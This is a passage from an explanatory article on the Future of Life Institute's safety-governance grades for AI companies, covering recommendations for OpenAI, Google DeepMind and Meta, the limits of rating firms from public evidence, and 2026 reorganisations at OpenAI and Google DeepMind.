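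| OpenAI | C | End its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C- | Appoint an executive risk officer and make clear who has the authority to decide |
| Meta | D+ | Strengthen protections for whistleblowers |

The Future of Life Institute gave five other companies lower governance grades, four of them an F, and did not include Microsoft. Its advice to OpenAI would turn the advisory group's recommendations into decisions that the chief executive could not reverse, which goes further than moving the safety teams. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release independently of the executives.

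The experts relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also sent out a survey, which five of the nine companies completed. Raters can check whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy or named a risk officer, but they normally can't tell whether a research chief has refused a request for chips or asked a tester to soften a report.

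Stelling and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in their own work, which scored whether a framework contained a commitment, even though a company might not follow it. Under either system, a company could earn credit for appointing a risk officer who never objected. Conversely, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even though its Safety Advisory Group has no veto.

Low ratings may be more informative than high ones. If a company has no written rule that lets anyone outside management stop a launch, an employee who wants to stop one has nothing to cite. The company might keep a stronger rule private, but then it could easily improve its rating by publishing it.

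The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI put its safety teams under research and before Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis. OpenAI's C therefore applies to an arrangement that the company replaced about a month later.
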